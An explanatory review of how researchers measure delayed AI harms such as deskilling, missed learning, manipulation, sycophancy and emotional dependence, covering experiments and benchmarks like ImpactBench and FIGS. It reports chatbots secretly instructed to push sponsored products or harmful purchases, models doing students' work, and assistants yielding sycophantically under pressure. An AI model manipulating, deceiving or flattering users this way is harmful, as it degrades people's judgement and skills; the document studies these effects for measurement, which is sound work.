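# Measuring AI harms that are hard to quantify: loss of human skills, social manipulation and early proxy measures

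## The harms in question and the terms used to measure them

Some harms from artificial intelligence appear in the people who use it, and may take months to emerge. Two examples are the loss of human skills and the manipulation of beliefs and choices. A person who relies on an AI system for some kind of work may get worse at doing it alone, or may never learn to. Someone who takes advice from an AI system may come to believe or buy something because the system bypassed their judgement. Researchers usually test AI systems by scoring their answers, which detects both harms poorly. They therefore use early measures, such as a test score without the AI or a change in opinion after a chat, as proxies for the harm.

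One case of skill loss involves experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using an AI tool that flags precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had the tool, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway.

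The example of manipulation used here is a shopping experiment from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Frequent e-book readers picked a book to receive from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the participants who talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to push those titles, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot had steered reported noticing any bias.

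### Deskilling, missed learning and cognitive offloading

Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person already had, through lack of practice. The word can also mean a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and the two senses can be confused. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with the definition about tasks, then applies the word to the erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. An automatic blood-pressure cuff immediately reduces the skill needed to take a reading. Studies of people try to determine whether nurses then forget how to take one by hand.

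Missed learning is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Medical writers call this never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) lists it alongside deskilling and mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs an AI system's errors into their own later reasoning. A trial at the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo also describes, looks like a case of missed learning. The researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz about what the task had taught them, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The assisted engineers presumably kept the skills they already had and just learned less from the session, although Lenharo presents the trial as a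 test of whether skills are being lost.

Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool, whether or not the person's skill suffers. Satellite navigation shows how offloading differs from deskilling and missed learning. A taxi driver who has known a city for twenty years offloads route-finding when she starts following her phone's directions. If she gets lost a few years later when the battery dies, she has deskilled. A colleague who has used a phone to navigate since arriving in the city, and never learned its layout, has missed learning. A driver who uses the phone on some trips and finds her own way on others may offload for years without losing her skill.

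Deskilling and missed learning have to be measured differently. To show deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier score for the same person, or something close to it. Missed learning involves no drop from an earlier score, so the researcher has to compare the person with somebody who learned without the tool. Both require an unassisted test, which measures how the person performs once the AI is gone, because, as Greengrass warns, good results with the AI may hide a loss. Lenharo recounts an older case that did not involve AI. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade, and nobody discovered that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks until the system was gone.

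Greengrass also separates two things that a clinician might offload. One is the work itself, such as recalling facts or ranking diagnoses. The other is checking the work. In this second kind, which he calls metacognitive offloading, the clinician stops judging independently whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the AI's output fits the case. This seems more worrying, since a person who has stopped checking is also less able to notice any decline.

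### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Much of the recent vocabulary for influence comes from a group led by researchers at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which openly uses incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, such as an imminent threat of bodily injury.

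Rational persuasion and manipulation both fall under this umbrella term. Both are defined as involving output that is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It can work without the person noticing, or it can openly stir up a fear or desire strong enough to override what they would otherwise judge best. Deception, or instilling a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. A chatbot can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by playing on somebody's guilt while saying nothing untrue.

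El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is clear in theory but hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. When a conversation mixes the two kinds of influence, an experimenter cannot tell from a participant's change of mind alone which part caused it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, restates the same definitions. It calls its measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because its conversations may contain both kinds of influence, though elsewhere it calls the same measure manipulative efficacy.

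Both papers divide the harm in two. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds, because the attempt fails to respect the person's ability to reason. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a belief or behaviour changes against the person's interest. Manipulation always involves process harm but doesn't always lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause harm. For example, somebody may follow excellent advice and give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

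In the book experiment, a process harm is much easier to show than an outcome harm. A chatbot that passes off a sponsor's interest as impartial advice misrepresents something that matters to the decision. But Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored titles at random, so these were on average no worse than the rest of the catalogue. Participants could also swap their book for one dollar, and those whom the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After the researchers revealed the scheme, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, so a few people did feel they had lost something.

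*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used purchasing scenarios that each offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive product or one designed to create dependence. People who talked to a chatbot with a hidden objective switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. For a neutral assistant, the paper gives the figure as 36% in its abstract and 28% in its results section. The purchases were hypothetical and nobody lost any money, but an ethical experiment probably can't get much closer to outcome harm.

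El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to target process harm, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. A suggestion to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. They also expect manipulative processes to produce bad outcomes more often than honest ones do. This is a plausible empirical claim, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

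### Sycophancy and emotional dependence

Studies of manipulation often also measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's view regardless of what is correct. A sycophantic answer may contain no praise, so it isn't always flattery in the strict sense of insincere praise, though people often describe it that way. El-Sayed and colleagues list both sycophancy and flattery among the features that build trust and rapport, which make a user more receptive to good arguments and to manipulation. Sycophancy mostly strengthens a view the user already holds, so it doesn't fit well with the idea of a chatbot changing somebody's mind.

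The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes emotional dependence on a chatbot as involving an intense need for it, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits such as self-deception. The report is a review of research, advised on by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It finds mixed evidence on AI companions, which are chatbots built for emotional engagement. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. Heavy use and loneliness could also each increase the other, and a single survey cannot separate these effects.

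### Benchmarks and proxy measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems so that people can compare them. A proxy measure is something people can measure now in place of a harm that is delayed, diffuse or unethical to induce. Whether a measure is a proxy depends on how people use it, so a benchmark score becomes one once a developer reads it as a sign of harm to users.

Medicine has long used proxies, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial includes an example. Pedersen and colleagues counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue. The count is a proxy for the rate at which doctors find adenomas, which are precancerous growths. A higher adenoma detection rate is associated with a lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.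 Separate studies support each of these two links. The candidate proxies for harms from AI fall into four types, which differ mainly in how many such links separate the measurement from the harm.

Measures of model behaviour cover only what the system produces. One such measure is propensity, which is how often a model produces a given behaviour, such as appealing to fear or inventing a deadline. DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative design patterns that Akbulut and colleagues discuss, scores models on sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged, among other things. Researchers can run these tests before anyone uses the product, but they are the least direct measures of harm because they don't measure anyone's beliefs or skills.

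Most experiments record short-term change in people, such as a belief rated from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, a choice of book, or a quiz score an hour after a coding task. For persuasion, this is called efficacy, meaning how far a model's behaviour changes what people believe or do. These measures can show that a real person has changed, at least for the moment, but not whether the change lasts until the following month or harms them.

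Researchers can also look for signs of these harms in usage records. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 700 million weekly users that they count, that comes to about a million people. Usage records cover ordinary life at a scale that no experiment can reach. But they show only messages, so any estimate of users' states of mind depends on how well the signs in the text match the condition. AI companies also hold most of the records.

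The last type is what people report about themselves. In a survey of US health-care workers that Lenharo cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey measures worry and is only indirect evidence about skill. Self-report has a more serious flaw as a measure of manipulation, because people who notice manipulation are less likely to fall for it. In Sabour and colleagues' purchasing scenarios, 87% of participants described the chatbot with the hidden objective as helpful.

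### The International AI Safety Report on human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues discuss skill loss and emotional dependence under the heading of autonomy, which they define as a capacity for self-rule. Its two parts are authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, by which they mean understanding, planning and self-regulation. On this view, both main harms reduce autonomy, deskilling by weakening competence and manipulation by weakening authenticity.

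They had limited evidence in February 2026. On skills, they rely partly on the study of Polish endoscopists, whose decline they give as 6%, though it was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the starting rate. They also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. Participants assessed themselves, and the link was a correlation, so people who already thought less critically may have used the tools more.

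The evidence is stronger for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. However, the experiment measured how people behave while using AI, and does not establish that anyone's skill has declined.

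Bengio and colleagues say the gaps exist because researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, outsiders have little access to records of real conversations, and few studies have followed the same users over time. This makes it hard to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. Bengio and colleagues consider this problem especially relevant to children, whose early use of AI may shape how their skills develop. Some researchers fear that individual losses could add up until people can no longer oversee AI systems in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative and note that researchers lack methods for detecting effects on that scale.

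## Why these harms resist benchmarks

Benchmarks work well when the harm is in the text. If a model produces a slur or instructions for making a weapon, a reader can identify the problem from the output alone. Skill loss and manipulation happen to a person, and the output that leads to them may look harmless.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) call these interaction harms in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*. They give the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but together the replies could make the student dependent and change how they make decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues object that most tests score a single reply to a single prompt and treat all users alike. They also say that the tests lack construct validity for these harms, meaning that the tests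 don't capture the concept they are meant to measure. For instance, a test of manipulative language measures what a model writes, not its effect on the reader.

### The harm arises between model and person

Two students can use the same assistant and end up with different skills if one asks for the answer to an algebra problem and the other asks for comments on her own attempt. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on how an assistant's design affects people's later work without it, concludes that deskilling depends on how people interact with AI and not just on whether they have it. A benchmark could check whether an assistant offers hints before answers, but it couldn't measure how many students would ignore them.

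Manipulation also depends on the person's response. If a shopping chatbot invents a deadline, one customer hurries to buy and another closes the page. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, points out that sycophancy is likewise only a proxy for harm. It compares evaluators to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

Process harm is a partial exception, because it doesn't depend on how the person responds. A test of outputs can detect it directly, provided the scorer can recognise manipulation. Deskilling has no equivalent, because an assistant does nothing wrong by answering a question.

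### The harm takes time

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes deskilling to many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable and even efficient. A radiologist who lets an AI system read one scan loses no measurable skill. Influence can build up in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one slightly biased answer may have little effect on a manager, while months of such answers could change whom the manager hires.

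This delay means a developer may replace a model before a year-long study of it is finished. The Center for Humane Technology says strong evidence about social media arrived only after a generation had grown up with it.

Following people for longer doesn't help much if the measures are weak. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three waves and inferred skill erosion from their stated confidence and growing use of AI. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. This is good evidence of cognitive offloading, but people can offload more work without getting worse at it.

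### The comparison with a life without the AI

Suppose a trainee scores 60 on a diagnostic test, uses an AI tool for a year, and then scores 70 without it. Her score has risen, but if similar trainees who never had the tool now score 80, she is ten points behind where she would have been.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that captures this comparison. At a given time *t*, it is:

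skilling effect = average outcome at *t* for people who had the AI until *t* and then lost it − average outcome at *t* for people who never had it

For the trainee, this gives 70 − 80 = −10. Wang and Baiocchi take a negative result to suggest deskilling, although this trainee has missed out on learning rather than lost a skill. The same comparison matters when scores do fall. A before-and-after comparison found the decline among the Polish endoscopists, but it cannot rule out that their patients or workload also changed.

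Some trials avoid a separate control group by switching the AI on and off at random from one decision to the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that this generally gives a biased answer if earlier assistance affects later decisions. Deskilling could make the bias especially misleading, because if using the AI has weakened a doctor's own judgement, her unassisted decisions get worse and the AI looks more helpful. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Researchers can then compare people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

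To measure manipulation, researchers also need to know what people would have done otherwise. In the book experiment, the group that used the ordinary search page provided this comparison. Outside an experiment, nobody knows what a particular customer would have bought. The choice of comparison also matters, because people without a chatbot still encounter adverts and salespeople.

### Differences between people and places

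The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway had conflicting results on whether doctors got worse, so a result from one group of doctors may not apply to another. The effect can also differ between parts of the same job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A test of how smoothly pilots handle the controls would miss most of this loss.

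A chatbot may behave differently towards different people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seems to be, and that they respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. A model could therefore manipulate some users and not others, and a fixed set of prompts would cover only the users the researchers imagined. Averages can also hide harm. If a chatbot talks a tenth of its users out of seeing a doctor and another tenth into seeing one, the share who see a doctor stays the same.

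### AI assistance hides the loss

People often perform well as long as they have AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access. The paper also describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. If their own skills had declined, neither their scores nor their self-assessments would have alerted them.

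*AI as Teammate* takes the opposite view and calls deskilling the most visible way AI can harm a trainee's skills, because someone who used to pass an assessment now does worse on it. The decline is visible if somebody repeats the assessment without the AI, but a hospital that always leaves the tool on has little reason to run that test.

An assistant can also conceal its influence on beliefs. Someone who suspects that a chatbot recommended a bad loan may ask the same chatbot for a second opinion and get an answer with the same bias. In the book experiment, most people the chatbot had steered reported no bias.

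### Limits on what researchers may do

A direct test of deskilling might randomly assign surgeons to years of heavy AI use, then measure whether they operate worse without it. An ethics board would probably reject this because of the risk to patients. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles instead, and describes the skill development it studied as short-term and task-specific. Researchers likewise cannot let a chatbot try to separate a lonely teenager from their friends, so they study manipulation using hypothetical purchases or books worth a few dollars.

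Ibrahim and colleagues suggest studying young people's interactions with AI and emotional attachment to it with simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. They warn that these simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups. Simulated users are also of little help in measuring deskilling, because they have no human skills to lose.

The ethical limit is looser when people are adopting a tool anyway and nobody knows whether it helps or harms them. Researchers can then randomise who gets it first, or study short-term effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but after it was taken away they did worse and were more likely to give up.

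### Small effects in large populations

Even an ethical trial with a good control group can be too small. Suppose that 50% of people choose a certain option without a chatbot, and 51% choose it after talking to one. A standard formula gives the number of people, *n*, that a trial needs in each arm:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.51. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if there were no effect, the trial would wrongly report one one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance that the trial would detect a real shift of this size. The first term comes to 7.84, the square bracket to 0.4999 and the squared difference to 0.0001. The trial therefore needs about 39,000 people in each arm, or 78,000 in total.

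Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes only about 385 people in each arm, and detecting one as large as the book experiment found takes fewer than 25. Liu's 1,222 participants were spread across several trials. If they had all been in a single trial with two equal arms and a yes-or-no outcome, a one-point shift would have produced a significant result only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there had been no shift.

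A shift this small can still matter. In an evenly divided electorate of ten million, moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the margin by 200,000 votes. If the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a growth fell from 25% to 24%, they would miss growths in 10,000 more patients for every million procedures. Detecting that fall would take about 29,000 procedures in each arm of a trial, and more if each doctor performed many of them, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

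These totals hold only if the effect lasts, reaches everyone and isn't cancelled out, but rival chatbots might push voters in opposite directions. So a small effect in a trial doesn't establish a large effect on society, though a trial that finds no effect may not rule out a large one.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure each person's belief before and after a conversation, or if they instruct the chatbot to manipulate people, which makes the effect easier to detect. However, what a chatbot can do under that instruction may be far from what it ordinarily does. A developer can run 78,000 automated conversations much more easily than it can recruit 78,000 people, but these conversations precisely measure only the model's behaviour, not its effect on people.

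### Which changes count as harms

Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether a change is bad. Many people can no longer recite their friends' phone numbers, and few regret it. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which warns about deskilling, accepts that adults who already know arithmetic can use a calculator with little or no harm to their abilities.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers provide the best-known basis for treating such losses as a reasonable trade. On their "extended mind" view, which Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise, a tool that somebody reliably uses can become part of their cognitive system. Tests would then need to assess the person with the tool, and testing them without it would be like giving an eye test without glasses. People can also use the time they save to learn something else. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that people and AI together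 are often more capable, and that meta-analyses of earlier technologies give reason not to expect a decline.

Losing a skill is arguably a harm if people need it when the tool fails, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes research on how more reliable systems erode such skills. A doctor who can no longer make a diagnosis may not notice when the AI gets one wrong. This differs from forgetting phone numbers, since people can still tell when the wrong person answers. Some skills may also be valuable in themselves. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite the philosopher Avigail Ferdman, who argues for protecting core human capacities, including the capacities to know, create and relate to others.

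Letting people decide for themselves which skills to give up may not be reliable, because a person's choice to use a tool is weak evidence that they would accept the loss. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a study in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term drawbacks.

Losing a skill seems harmful in some cases and acceptable in others. The loss looks most harmful when people still have to work without the tool or check what it does, or when they never agreed to give up the skill. The same decline in map-reading might be harmless for a tourist and dangerous for a mountain rescuer. A test taken without the tool can measure the decline, but someone has to judge whether it is harmful.

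Measuring harmful persuasion requires a similar judgement, because some persuasion is beneficial. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and many people would welcome help to give up smoking. There is still a good case for measuring all changes of mind. Researchers then don't have to rule on contested political questions, and a model that can persuade people of true things may also be able to persuade them of false ones. But such a measure would not distinguish a doctor who convinces patients to take their medicine from a fraudster.

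Researchers can judge the method, as El-Sayed and colleagues did when they separated manipulation from rational persuasion, or the result, as Sabour and colleagues did when they decided in advance which purchases were harmful. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) raises the question of who should make such choices, noting that clinicians and teachers may be well placed to recognise important effects on people but often lack the technical means to build a benchmark.

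### How far the criticism of model-only tests holds

Ibrahim and colleagues based their criticism of single-reply tests on reviews from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since built more tests that run over many turns. The criticism still partly holds. *ImpactBench* cites a finding that single-turn tests may not reliably predict how a model behaves over a conversation, although the finding concerns task performance, not effects on people. Longer tests also need something to play the user. The Center for Humane Technology notes that this is usually another model or a fixed script, neither of which is much like a person.

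Ibrahim and colleagues' point about construct validity is stronger. The inconsistent link that Akbulut and colleagues found between manipulative behaviour and changed minds supports it. But Ibrahim and colleagues object mainly to static tests that nobody has validated in experiments with people. They accept that once such an experiment has linked a model's behaviour to an effect, researchers can test for that behaviour cheaply without people.

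Ibrahim and colleagues probably overstate how gradual these harms are. The book experiment changed people's choices in one conversation, and Liu found worse performance without months of use. A study that shows people a single AI-written message counts as static by their definition, yet it can measure a change in belief. Brief experiments with people can detect some of these effects, even if they miss slower ones.

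*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between three orders of effects. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes that may follow from AI's role in society. For a tutoring chatbot, the first-order question is whether it gets algebra right, the second-order question is whether its pupils can do algebra a year later, and the third-order question is whether schools stop teaching algebra. The paper argues that benchmarks measure only first-order effects.

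This distinction explains why we can learn so little about skill loss from a good benchmark score, but it combines two differences, one between outputs and people and the other between immediate and later effects. A person who picks a different book straight after a conversation has changed immediately, so the change is neither an output nor a long-term result. Many existing experiments measure such immediate effects on people.

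Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system under partly controlled conditions over days or weeks. Researchers would randomly assign people and combine records of their conversations with surveys. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have a reputation for being slow and expensive, and that even results from thousands of people do not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the workforce. A few weeks may also be too short to show a loss of skills.

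They also say that no infrastructure or community exists for evaluating second-order effects, which seems too strong. Wang and Baiocchi found 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms, 149 of them in medicine. Researchers have also followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. However, only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use, and Wang and Baiocchi say that how to measure deskilling rigorously "remains an open question".

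### How much safety research covers these harms

To count how often AI research deals with deskilling and addiction, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2022 and 2025. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, they classed over 2,000 as work on safety and only 10 as work on threats to cognition or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling in these proceedings and two on addiction. They also searched the documents that seven developers published about their models, and concluded that the developers gave these threats far less attention than topics such as hate speech or cyberattacks.

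The counts are rough. The published keyword list has only three entries for deskilling ("offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation"), so the search would miss a paper on missed learning that used only the term "skill formation". Chalkidis and Søgaard did not check the conference results by hand, and they describe the search as an approximation of general trends. Still, 10 papers is only about 0.5% of the safety papers, so better keywords would have to find a great many more to change the overall result.

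The choice of conferences matters more, because the count leaves out the medical journals and the human-computer interaction conference that published much of the research Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves cite on skill loss. They did check one conference on the social effects of computing and found similar trends. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about technical AI research, but does not show that researchers in general have neglected the subject. The technical field may also be changing, since *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) lists Liu's trials as a 2026 paper at the Conference on Language Modeling, a technical venue outside the count.

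A second review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, but left out effects on people and society because these depend on how people use a model. This limit was reasonable for a study of models, but the review therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim about deskilling. Even on the seven topics it covered, developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial.

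Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, though they say their list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies have to comply with laws on discrimination and illegal content, but they have little commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less. Researchers may also prefer problems where they can make quick progress. Violent or sexual content is visible in a single output, whereas a test for dependence might have to follow a user across many conversations.

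## Benchmarks of model behaviour and conversations with simulated users

Some newer benchmarks test a whole conversation instead of a single reply. One language model plays the user and talks to the model under test, and another checks the transcript for a particular behaviour. Like other tests of model behaviour, these benchmarks measure a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, not the effects on people.

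### How ImpactBench works

A team led by MIT Media Lab researchers built ImpactBench, a broad benchmark that scores ten models on hundreds of behaviours that might help or harm users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the process.

The team starts with a construct, the concept they want to measure, such as support for a student's own learning. Clinicians, teachers and other experts can propose constructs, and the team takes others from existing benchmarks. Support for learning isn't directly visible in a transcript, so the team turns it into observable criteria. These might include whether the assistant offers steps the student can try alone and whether it does the student's work. Language models draft the criteria and researchers review them. The suite has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, made up of 460 criteria for good behaviour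 and 349 for bad behaviour.

A language model then writes three situations for each metric and adapts each one to a teenager and to an adult, which gives six scenarios per metric. Each scenario gives the simulated user a persona, a goal and a hidden aim of drawing out bad behaviour. The simulated user has to raise certain points at set turns, so that every model faces the same critical moments. Otherwise it responds freely to what the assistant writes, with some typos to make its messages look natural. With 809 metrics and ten models, this produces 48,540 conversations.

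Finally, an LLM judge reads each transcript and decides whether the behaviour is present. A model passes if it shows a good behaviour or avoids a bad one, so a higher pass rate is always better. Experts who checked samples rated 75.9% of the scenarios as good or very good tests of their metrics and 81.4% of the conversations as realistic.

### Results on learning and skills

Models did worst in learning and skill development among the benchmark's 14 areas. They showed the good behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the bad ones in only 16.3%, compared with 68.7% and 53.1% over the whole benchmark. They often did a student's analytical work, or made a recommendation when the user needed to reason it through. In one conversation, the assistant would have looked like a good tutor in a test of only its first reply, because it began by asking for the student's own ideas, but it ended up supplying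 a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

When the simulated user was a teenager, models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer small steps for the user to attempt alone. This is worrying if it also happens in ordinary use, since teenagers have more basic skills left to learn.

The 16.3% comes from conversations in which simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so it does not mean that assistants undermine learning in five out of six ordinary conversations. Experts judged that 70.9% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. The learning criteria may also be harder to meet than the others, because they can require an assistant to withhold what the user asks for, such as an essay, and developers generally train assistants to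 be helpful.

The scores are probably more useful for finding weak areas than for choosing a model. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding bad behaviour and 15.9 points for showing good behaviour. But some models with similar scores swapped ranks when the team changed the benchmarks' weights.

### What agreement with experts shows

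The team asked an outside panel of experts in psychology, communication and human-AI interaction to review conversations for 18 of the metrics. The panel gave 297 ratings, and its majority verdict matched the LLM judge's in 83.3% of cases. The team also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. The correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is very common. If a judge and an expert each label 90% of transcripts harmful at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

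A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. ImpactBench's figures imply that chance would produce 50% agreement, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) is about 0.667. The judge's agreement with the panel was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

This is a reasonable result, but it may rest on very few cases. Fifteen matches out of 18 would give 83.3%, so the team may have compared just one verdict for each metric. If so, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%. The experts also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that works for more than two raters, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across metrics. For metrics near the bottom of that range, the majority verdict is a weak standard for assessing the judge.

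Even perfect agreement with experts would show only that the judge reads transcripts as they do. If an assistant writes a student's essay, a real student might copy it and learn nothing, or might study it and write a better one next time. The transcript can't show which would happen, because the student in it is a language model. Experts who share the benchmark designers' theory of learning would agree with the judge even if that theory were wrong. MIT Media Lab accepts that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* leaves the link between the behaviours and users' eventual outcomes to future research.

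### What longer conversations add

DarkBench, the earlier benchmark of manipulative design patterns, scores a model's reply to a single prompt, so it can't detect when an assistant gives sound advice at first but abandons it after the user has complained four times.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure with 500 scenarios, in each of which a simulated user sends five messages and gets five replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulated test data. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 4 on sycophancy and on "calibrated validation", which is whether the assistant acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions.

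In 94% of the sycophancy failures, and 99% of the most severe ones, the sentence that the judge quoted as the clearest evidence came after the first reply. This is partly because the most common failure was giving way to pressure, which an assistant can't do before the user applies any. The judge also quoted the clearest sentence rather than the earliest, so some failures may have begun sooner. However, an assistant can lean towards the user's view without any pressure, and only 17% of the quotes for that failure came from the first reply. Even allowing for these problems, a single-turn test would probably miss a lot of sycophancy.

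The FIGS judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For sycophancy, kappa was 0.75 between the judge and a panel of three people, and 0.60 between pairs of panel members. This comparison favours the judge because using the panel's median score reduces the effect of individual errors. On a separate set of conversations that one person labelled, kappa was 0.63.

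Five messages are still few compared with months of use. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 days of conversation between companion chatbots and users in four age groups from 3 to 29. It tested six models on 24 risks, such as encouraging a child to treat the chatbot as alive, using three personas per risk with different levels of psychological vulnerability. This gave 432 trials, totalling 12,960 simulated days. One part of the system wrote each day's situation, another updated the user's psychological state, and a judge scored the chatbot's safety from 0 to 4.

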